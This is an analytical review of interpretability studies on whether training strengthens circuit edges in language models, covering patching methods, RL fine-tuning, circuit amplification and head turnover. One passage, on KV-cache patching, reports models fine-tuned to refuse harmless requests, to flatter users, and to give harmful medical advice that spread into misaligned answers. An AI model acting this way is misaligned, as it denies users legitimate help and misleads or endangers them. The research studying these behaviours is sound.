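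In the example at the start of this section, copying only the edge's weight from the trained network into the untrained one would raise the effect from 2 to 3 if the weight had grown, but leave it at 2 if the sender or the sensitivity had changed instead. If both the weight and the sensitivity had risen to 1.5, the trained network's effect would be 4.5, an increase of 2.5. Copying either one alone would increase the effect by 1, so the separate increases would add up to 2. The remaining 0.5 comes from changing both together.

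Instruction following has no single right token to use as a metric. Sun and colleagues therefore find a direction in the tuned model's residual stream that distinguishes prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. Their metric is how closely the stream matches that direction:

score = (match with the component's weights copied − match in base model) / (match in tuned model − match in base model)

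If the match is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the tuned model and 0.35 with one neuron's weights copied, that neuron scores 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25.

Sun and colleagues also patched activations, inserting the tuned model's activations into the base model's run on the same input. For the instruction to answer in capital letters, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly picked out neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged the tuned model, but restoring them to the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. They conclude that tuning changed the early neurons, and that the heads mainly gather and pass on the resulting signal.

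This is the distinction between weight and signal in a real model. A head can carry a much stronger signal after training because an earlier part of the model changed. The evidence has gaps, however. The study copied only the query and output weights of heads, because some models share keys and values between heads, and this may understate what the heads learned. It also covered only the six instructions, out of a larger set, for which it found a reliable direction.

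Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours for a model with 3 billion parameters. A gradient estimate, which multiplies each weight's change by the slope of the metric with respect to that weight, took 6 seconds. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model, but on only 49% in a model with 13 billion parameters.

Weight patching changes all of a component's outgoing edges at once, so it can't show which edge mattered. For a single edge, one could split the attribution score, which is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input. Multiplying the trained model's sender change by the untrained model's gradient would show how much of the increase came from the sender's side. Using the untrained model's sender change and the trained model's gradient would show how much came from the receiver and everything after it. Both calculations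 require the two models to use the same coordinates for the residual stream, which seems reasonable after brief fine-tuning but doubtful for checkpoints far apart in a model's original training.

### A fair before-and-after comparison

A researcher has to establish that an edge's effect changed before asking why. They should test the old and new models with the same prompts, metric and kind of replacement value. They should take counterfactual activations from the model being tested, since an activation from the old model may be unnatural in the new one.

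The scores also need rescaling, because training can increase every effect at once. Suppose the gap in logit difference between the clean and counterfactual runs grows from 1 to 4, while the size of one edge's effect grows from 0.2 to 0.6. The raw effect has tripled, but the edge's share of the gap has fallen from 20% to 15%. Both figures are worth reporting, especially since the share is meaningless if the untrained model can't do the task and its gap is close to zero.

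The edges that score highest in the trained model will tend to look strengthened even if scores only drift at random during training, because edges that drifted upwards are more likely to be picked. Picking the edges on separate prompts removes the bias from noisy measurements, but not the bias from drift. A better comparison also tracks the top edges of the earlier model and random edges in the same layers. If the random edges' scores grew by the same proportion, the growth isn't specific to the behaviour.

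Tracking a fixed list of edges can miss a mechanism that moves to other edges during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks how Pythia-1B learns to make verbs agree with their subjects. Early in training, a head in layer 15 carries most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Later, a head in layer 13 takes over, and most of the neurons involved switch to writing to that head or reading from it. Someone who measured only a neuron's edge to the layer-15 head would see it weaken and might conclude that the neuron had stopped contributing. Scoring every edge at several checkpoints would avoid this mistake.

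### Do units that are active together work together?

If networks followed Hebb's rule, joint activity would help identify which units have formed a working group. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested whether it does in trained models. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded whether each attention head was more focused than usual, meaning that its largest attention weight was above that head's median. Xu then grouped heads that tended to be more focused than usual on the same texts, set one group's outputs to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets, each with the same number of heads as the group.

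OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B are ordinary transformers. The third model, OLMoE, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. On natural text, Xu found clear groups in OLMoE only after sorting the texts by which blocks they used.

| Model | Text | Heads in group | Change in loss, group removed | Change in loss, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
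| Pythia 1B | Artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B | Natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B | Natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE | Natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

Removing any of the four groups in the ordinary models did more damage than removing the random sets. Removing the OLMoE group improved the model's predictions, and improved them even more on texts that weren't used to find the group. Xu concludes that joint activity can suggest a circuit but can't confirm one.

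I think even the positive results are weaker than they look. OLMo's accuracy on the artificial text was only 1% before any heads were removed, so it had little room to fall. The drops on natural text are more convincing, from 28% to 10% in OLMo and from 28% to 21% in Pythia. But those groups were in the first few layers, and Xu does not describe matching the random comparison heads by layer in these two tests, so the extra damage might come partly from removing early heads. Xu also used existing labels of what each head does to choose which group to test, so the groups were not selected by joint activity alone.

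The results provide even less evidence about edges. All five heads in OLMo's first group are in the same layer, so none of them can send a signal to another. They were active together, presumably because they responded to the same input.

Gong and colleagues found a similar gap between joint activity and function on the name task. They ranked heads by how closely the size of each head's output followed that of the heads that copy "Mary". This ranking placed a known backup head above another head 93% of the time, compared with 94% for their causal method. But the heads it selected were worse at reproducing what happens when the real backups are missing, even though holding the selected heads at their clean outputs changed the logit difference about twice as much.

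Xu also repeated the removal test earlier in training, on heads whose final roles were known. After 512 steps, the Pythia heads that attend to the previous token already had a sharp attention pattern, but removing them did no damage. In OLMo, after 1,000 steps, the heads that would later attend to the first token showed no such pattern yet, but removing them lowered accuracy far more than removing random heads.

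## Does training strengthen edges in real models?

Edge effects often grow during training, but the evidence comes mainly from averages over whole models and from attention heads whose roles researchers already knew. Most before-and-after studies measure effects on the output, and some measure signals. None of the studies below tracks the weight behind an individual edge, which is what Hebb's rule describes.

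### Average edge scores after reinforcement learning

The most direct comparison comes from Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*. They scored the edges in four pairs of language models, where each model had about 7 billion parameters. The first model in each pair had learned from worked solutions, and the second was the same model after further training.

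In three pairs, the further training was online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those with the highest rewards. PPO and GRPO are two algorithms for this. The fourth pair used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers that researchers collect beforehand or update only occasionally.

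The nodes were whole attention layers and whole MLP blocks, so a model with 32 layers has only about 2,000 edges. Each edge score is a gradient estimate of how much the loss would change if the receiver got zeros from that sender. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the answer it has just written. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 problems that both models in a pair had solved with answers of similar length. They scored only the opening part of each answer, then averaged the absolute scores over all edges and problems.

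The table shows these averages, in units of 0.0001, for three sets of mathematics problems. The averages for each pair use the longest opening that fitted in memory, which was between 10% and 50% of the average answer's length.

| Models | Further training | MATH | College Math | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 5.64 → 6.02 (+7%) | 5.87 → 5.99 (+2%) | 5.76 → 6.52 (+13%) |
| Mistral | PPO | 3.58 → 4.05 (+13%) | 3.87 → 4.47 (+16%) | 3.01 → 3.60 (+20%) |
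| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | 4.51 → 5.59 (+24%) | 5.15 → 5.76 (+12%) | 6.71 → 7.72 (+15%) |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 4.39 → 4.21 (−4%) | 3.71 → 3.53 (−5%) | 4.94 → 4.90 (−1%) |

With shorter openings included, the average rose in 26 of 30 comparisons after online reinforcement learning, and all four exceptions were in DeepSeek-Math. After DPO, it rose in only 3 of 11 comparisons.

These results measure strengthening as a rise in edges' effect, so they don't show whether any weight or signal grew. A change in the model's certainty could produce the same rise. If the model's probability for its own words fell from 0.95 to 0.94, the slope at the chosen word's logit (the word's probability minus 1) would grow in size from 0.05 to 0.06, and the estimated scores of all the edges leading to that logit would tend to rise too. That 20% increase in the slope is larger than the 13% rise for Mistral on MATH. Zhang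 and colleagues did not rescale the scores to allow for this, and they scored each model on its own text, so the texts differed between models. Another problem is that zero replacement also counts edges that only keep the text grammatical.

The DPO pair makes it harder to argue that higher edge scores explain better mathematics. Its average edge score fell, but its accuracy on MATH rose from 75.7% to 82.6%, about the same gain as the distilled Qwen pair's (88.4% to 95.4%). With only one DPO pair, it's unclear whether the edge score fell because of DPO or because of something else about those two models.

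Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. They say a model that learns from its own varied answers has to use routes that supervised training had left almost unused. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K at two sampling temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of 0.6, the average edge score rose clearly until about step 120, and accuracy reached 51.2%. At 1.0, the score rose less and accuracy levelled off at around 36.5%.

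Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the view that stronger and more diverse edge activity causes the improvement. But temperature changes the whole course of training, so the rise in edge scores might be an effect of learning rather than its cause. The higher temperature also produced more varied answers but less growth, which complicates their explanation. They respond that too much variety is noise, which is plausible, but two temperatures are too few to show at what point variety stops being useful.

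### Did the strongest edges gain the most?

Under a plain Hebbian rule the strongest connections grow fastest, and under a normalised one some strengthen as others weaken. Either way, the scores should become more concentrated in a few edges.

Zhang and colleagues measured concentration by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far from the rest. If one edge in 100 scores 1 and the others score 0, the kurtosis is 95. If two edges score 1, it falls to 45. Multiplying every score by the same number changes the average but not the kurtosis.

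Kurtosis fell in all twelve comparisons in the table above. On MATH, it fell from 303 to 189 for DeepSeek-Math and from 285 to 220 for Mistral. (It rose for Mistral with the shortest openings, where the average scores were also hundreds of times smaller than usual.) Many individual edges also strengthened for Mistral on MATH, so the fall there was not only due to the top edges shrinking. The pattern of edge scores also varied more between problems after training.

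This fits poorly with the simple Hebbian expectation. A Hebbian rule with a maximum weight could still produce it, since the strongest connections would stop growing while weaker ones caught up. Each edge joins two blocks with millions of weights between them, so the scores are far from a direct test of Hebb's rule. Kurtosis also fell after DPO, where the average did not rise, so scores can spread more evenly across edges without growing overall.

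### Fine-tuning on a task the model already knows

Earlier researchers followed particular circuits through training and mainly found that training amplified them. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, the task of following the state of things described in a text. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025), Prakash's group found that fine-tuning on code, mathematics and instructions improved the mechanism the model already had.

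Chhabra and colleagues tested whether the same holds when fine-tuning targets the task itself. They trained GPT-2 Small on the name task for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training sentences). At several points they searched for the circuit again by hand, using path patching and activation patching. They also ran the original 26-head circuit inside each fine-tuned model. The difference between the two circuits' results measures how much the newly added components contribute.

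| Epochs | Logit difference, whole model | Logit difference, new circuit | Difference from original circuit | As a share of new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 | 19% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 | 10% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 | 2% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 | 2% |

The logit difference was about 3.6 before fine-tuning. The circuit grew from 1.92% of the model after one epoch to 2.68% after 100, but the original components accounted for nearly all of the final logit difference. The new components had the same kinds of functions as the old ones. For example, head 10.10 was originally a backup for the heads that copy "Mary". After three epochs it behaved like a copying head, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

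That contribution is 4.5 times as large as before, but the model's logit difference also more than tripled, so the head's share of it rose only from about 11% to 16%. GPT-2 Small already preferred the right name in over 99% of sentences, so most of the increase makes a correct preference stronger. The measurements also use sentences from the fine-tuning data, so some of the growth may not carry over to other sentences. Redundancy between the old and new heads could also hide part of the new components' role.

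Some evidence suggests that the heads' signals changed, not just the scale of the output. Head 9.9, one of the original copying heads, attended much less to the repeated name after fine-tuning. When Chhabra and colleagues copied the attention patterns of the circuit's heads from the fine-tuned model into the original one, the heads performed their roles better. But an attention pattern depends on both a head's own weights and what earlier components send it, so this doesn't show which of the two changed.

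The heads that lower the logit of the right name also became stronger, and stayed so in longer training. One explanation is that these heads react to the copying heads, so stronger copying would produce stronger suppression even if the suppressing heads' own weights had not changed. This is simpler than a Hebbian explanation, in which these heads could strengthen because they are active on the same sentences as the copying heads. The increase does look more natural under a Hebbian rule than under gradient descent, which should weaken a component that opposes the right answer.

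### Damaging a circuit and restoring it

If amplification comes from training the existing heads to perform their functions better, training on wrong answers should make them perform worse. Chhabra and colleagues tested this by altering the fine-tuning data. In one version, every sentence ended with a random name that had not appeared earlier in it, so copying a name from the sentence no longer helped. In another, every sentence ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark".

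After three epochs on the random names, in a sentence about John and Mary, the model still gave "Mary" a slightly higher logit (21.70) than "Elizabeth" (21.40), which was not in the sentence, and "Melissa" (21.34). The copying heads had completely lost their ability to copy the right name. Most of the change was in heads that already belonged to the circuit, and the model had not developed a separate mechanism to suppress the answer.

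Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the damaged models on the correct sentences. The original mechanisms came back within a few epochs, a recovery they call neuroplasticity. It was fast possibly because much of the circuit had survived. The model can still detect a repeated name when its copying heads fail, and retraining could then reconnect those heads to a working signal. Gradient descent would also find a nearby solution first, so weight decay and Hebbian growth aren't needed to explain the recovery.

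This experiment is better evidence than amplification alone that training acts on particular parts of a circuit, because the changes followed the data in both directions. But its results are mostly about heads. Showing that edges weakened and recovered would require measuring the effects of the same edges at all three stages.

### Fine-tuning on a task the model cannot do

Amplification is to be expected when a model already has a working mechanism. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematical tasks on which its models did badly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 15.7% to about 93% on completing number sequences, from 18.8% to about 93% on finding least common multiples, and from 18.3% to about 81% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300.

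They fine-tuned most models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. At the start and at ten later checkpoints, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then counted how many nodes and edges had entered or left the circuit since the previous checkpoint, and divided the average count by the number in the initial circuit.

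On this measure, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The changes shrank as accuracy levelled off. Edges appeared and vanished mostly in the middle layers, while the early layers changed little. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers. Wang and colleagues also found that edges changed more than nodes when they used two other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, when they fine-tuned all the weights, and when they tested two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by rearranging connections.

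The result does not show that edges strengthened. The circuit always contains the top 5% of edges, so each edge that enters replaces another. If training doubled the effect of every edge, no edge would enter or leave. An edge can also drop out without weakening if others overtake it. Since the ranking uses absolute scores, an edge that switches from opposing the right answer to supporting it may appear unchanged.

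Comparing edge changes with node changes can also mislead, because some excess of edge changes is built into the measure. A node stays in the circuit as long as it has at least one edge there. Suppose a circuit has the edges A to C and B to D, and training replaces them with A to D and B to C. Both edges have changed, but the circuit still has the same four nodes. Random noise in the scores would also produce more edge changes than node changes.

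A baseline would help here, such as the number of edges that change between two samples of problems at the same checkpoint. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they altered 10% to 90% of the problems and searched for the circuit again. The circuits in the pretrained and fine-tuned models were much more stable than those in a model with random weights. This makes the scores more credible, but it doesn't show how much of the change during fine-tuning goes beyond what altering the problems would cause.

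They also used the edge changes to guide fine-tuning, which provides a partial check. They fine-tuned the original model again, with larger LoRA corrections in the five layers where the edges had changed most. With numbers up to 300, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. On sequences it was 92.2%, compared with 81.7%. These are averages over five runs. The layers with many edge changes therefore seem to be good places for further learning. A comparison with other middle layers would show whether the edge scores add anything to the general rule that middle layers matter.

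A model may still reuse old edges for new tasks. Wang and colleagues combined two circuits, one for addition or subtraction and one for multiplication or division, and compared the result with the circuit for problems that need both steps, such as (61 − 45) × 45. The combined circuit and the two-step circuit shared 69 of their top 100 edges. The addition and multiplication circuits shared 51 of their top 100 with each other, so much of that overlap is common to arithmetic problems in general.

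### Can the important parts be predicted before training?

If fine-tuning only amplified existing mechanisms, the parts that matter for a task before training would also be the right parts to train. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested this in Mistral-7B. They compared several ways of choosing 20% of the model's weights by fine-tuning only the weights each method chose.

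The simplest method is to choose the weights with the highest attribution scores in the original model. Their own method tries to predict the scores after training, in these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model very slightly, on 1% of the data and at 1% of the usual learning rate.
2. Use the resulting weight changes as an estimate of the direction in which training will move the model.
3. Estimate how fast each attribution score changes along that direction, both at the start and at a point much further along.
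4. Multiply the average of the two rates by the distance, and add the result to the original score.

Suppose a score is 0.2 before training, and rises by 0.01 per unit of distance at the start and by 0.03 per unit at a point 10 units away. The average of the two rates is 0.02, so the predicted score at that point is 0.2 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.4. Nobody knows in advance how far training will go, so Chen and colleagues average the predictions over ten distances.

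| How the 20% of weights were chosen | Accuracy, true-or-false logic | Accuracy, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| By scores in the original model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| By scores after the slight fine-tuning | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| By predicted scores | 98.5% | 98.8% |

On the logic task, the original scores were no better than a random choice. On arithmetic they helped, but far less than the predictions did. So when a model has yet to learn a task, the parts that influence its answer do not reliably show which parts need training. This counts against pure amplification and fits the turnover that Wang and colleagues found.

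It is less direct evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because freezing 80% of the weights confines learning to the rest. A set of weights can be good to train even if unrestricted training would mainly change others. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly on the name task by comparing their predicted top 50 components with the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned model. The overlap improved as they made the trial run smaller, but the run became unreliable when it used only one or two examples. However, they scored weights and components rather than edges, and an edge's effect could grow while the components at both ends kept the same rank.

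### Heads change places during pretraining

Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through pretraining in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published 154 checkpoints for each model, spanning 300 billion tokens of training text.

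At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They studied four tasks, including the name task and Greater-Than. Heads that copy names appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of very different sizes, either while the models were learning the name task or just before.

The heads didn't keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which had made the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 was taking it on. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout these changes.

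To find out whether the overall method had changed too, they used path patching on groups of heads. For each step of the name task, they computed

importance = effect of patching the group's signals / effect of patching every component that could send signals to the same place

For example, one ratio measured how much of the total influence on the copying heads came from the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Once the circuit had formed, these ratios were stable and mostly above 50%, and those for the heads that act directly on the output were above 70%. The ratios did not change sharply when individual heads swapped roles.

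So an edge to head 4.6 could become important and then unimportant while other heads continued to carry out the same step of the calculation. In the Pythia-1B syntactic circuit described in the previous section, one head similarly takes over from another. One edge may therefore strengthen as others weaken, with little change in their total strength. Someone who compared a checkpoint from the middle of training with the last one would see strengthened edges and might wrongly conclude that they gave the model an ability it already had.

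The ratios don't show whether the raw effects grew, because a group's importance stays the same if its effect and the total both double. Tigges and colleagues also chose the groups again at each checkpoint, so the ratios show that the models' method was stable but not that any particular edge was. The tasks were easy enough for small models, and harder tasks may allow more than one method.

### Is the change in the signal or in the receiver?

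*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) separated changes in the signal from changes in how the model responds to it, but for whole models, not for single edges.

When a transformer writes an answer, its attention heads read keys and values computed at earlier tokens. The KV cache stores these so that the model doesn't recompute them for every new token. Loos and Eberle let a fine-tuned model process the prompt, then gave its cache to the original model, which wrote the answer with its own weights. They also did the reverse. If the original model shows the new behaviour when it reads the fine-tuned model's cache, a change in the cached signal is enough to produce that behaviour.

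They tested three models with up to 8 billion parameters on 12 behaviours, all trained with LoRA:

| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Original model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the original cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests | Mostly shows the behaviour | Mostly loses it |
| Dispositions | Harmful advice, flattering agreement | Often shows it | Mostly loses it |
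| Capabilities | Extracting records, converting spelling to pronunciation | Mostly does not show it | Mostly keeps it |

A Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of unrelated prompts. The original model gave none on its own, but gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's keys and values throughout the prompt and the answer. Most of the effect came from a few positions, especially the fixed tokens that surround every prompt. Those tokens were the same in all the training examples, so fine-tuning could tie the behaviour to them.

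For conventions and dispositions, then, the original model could already respond to the relevant signal, and fine-tuning mainly taught it to send that signal. Edge patching would show a larger effect for edges that carry information from the prompt to the answer, even if the receiving side had not changed. Capabilities depended more on changes in the model's processing while it wrote the answer.

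The separation was less clean with higher learning rates or when all the weights were fine-tuned. In those cases, conventions tended to survive even when the fine-tuned model ran without its own cache, so the changed weights could also produce the behaviour without it. The method also replaces the keys and values for every head at once, so it tests thousands of edges together. A change in the cache still results from changed weights, at the earlier positions where the model processed the prompt.

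### Amplified, new or widespread?

These studies suggest three accounts of what training does to edges. It may amplify the edges a model already uses, form new circuits by bringing in different edges, or change a large number of edges slightly. The accounts sound like rivals, but one change can fit all three. Here are invented effect sizes for six edges:

| | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Edge 4 | Edge 5 | Edge 6 |
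|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After training | 14 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who tracks the two main edges will report amplification, since both grew. One who defines the circuit as the top three edges will report that edge 4 replaced edge 3, although edge 3 did not weaken. One who averages all six edges will report widespread growth, since the average score rose from 4.2 to 6. That researcher will also report that scores became less concentrated at the top, since the two main edges' share of the total fell from 72% to 67%.

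This may partly explain why the published results disagree. Chhabra and colleagues started from a circuit with known roles, Wang and colleagues counted changes in a list of fixed relative size, and Zhang and colleagues averaged over every edge. Each choice makes one kind of change easier to find than the others.

The tasks also differed in how well the model could do them before training. Amplification is best supported where the model could already do the task, as with the names, while turnover among edges is more convincing where the model began with low accuracy. The failure of the original scores to guide fine-tuning also supports turnover. Wang and colleagues use this difference in starting ability to explain why their results differ from earlier ones. Applying one measure to a familiar and an unfamiliar task in the same model would be an easy way to test this explanation.

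The claim that widespread change makes a model better has the weakest support. A change in the model's certainty can move all the gradient scores together, and the DPO model improved without the rise in scores. The fall in kurtosis is stronger evidence because a common change of scale can't cause it, but it shows only that the scores became more even, not that the weaker edges contributed to the better answers. A direct test would be to patch those edges back to their values from before training and check whether the gain in accuracy disappears.
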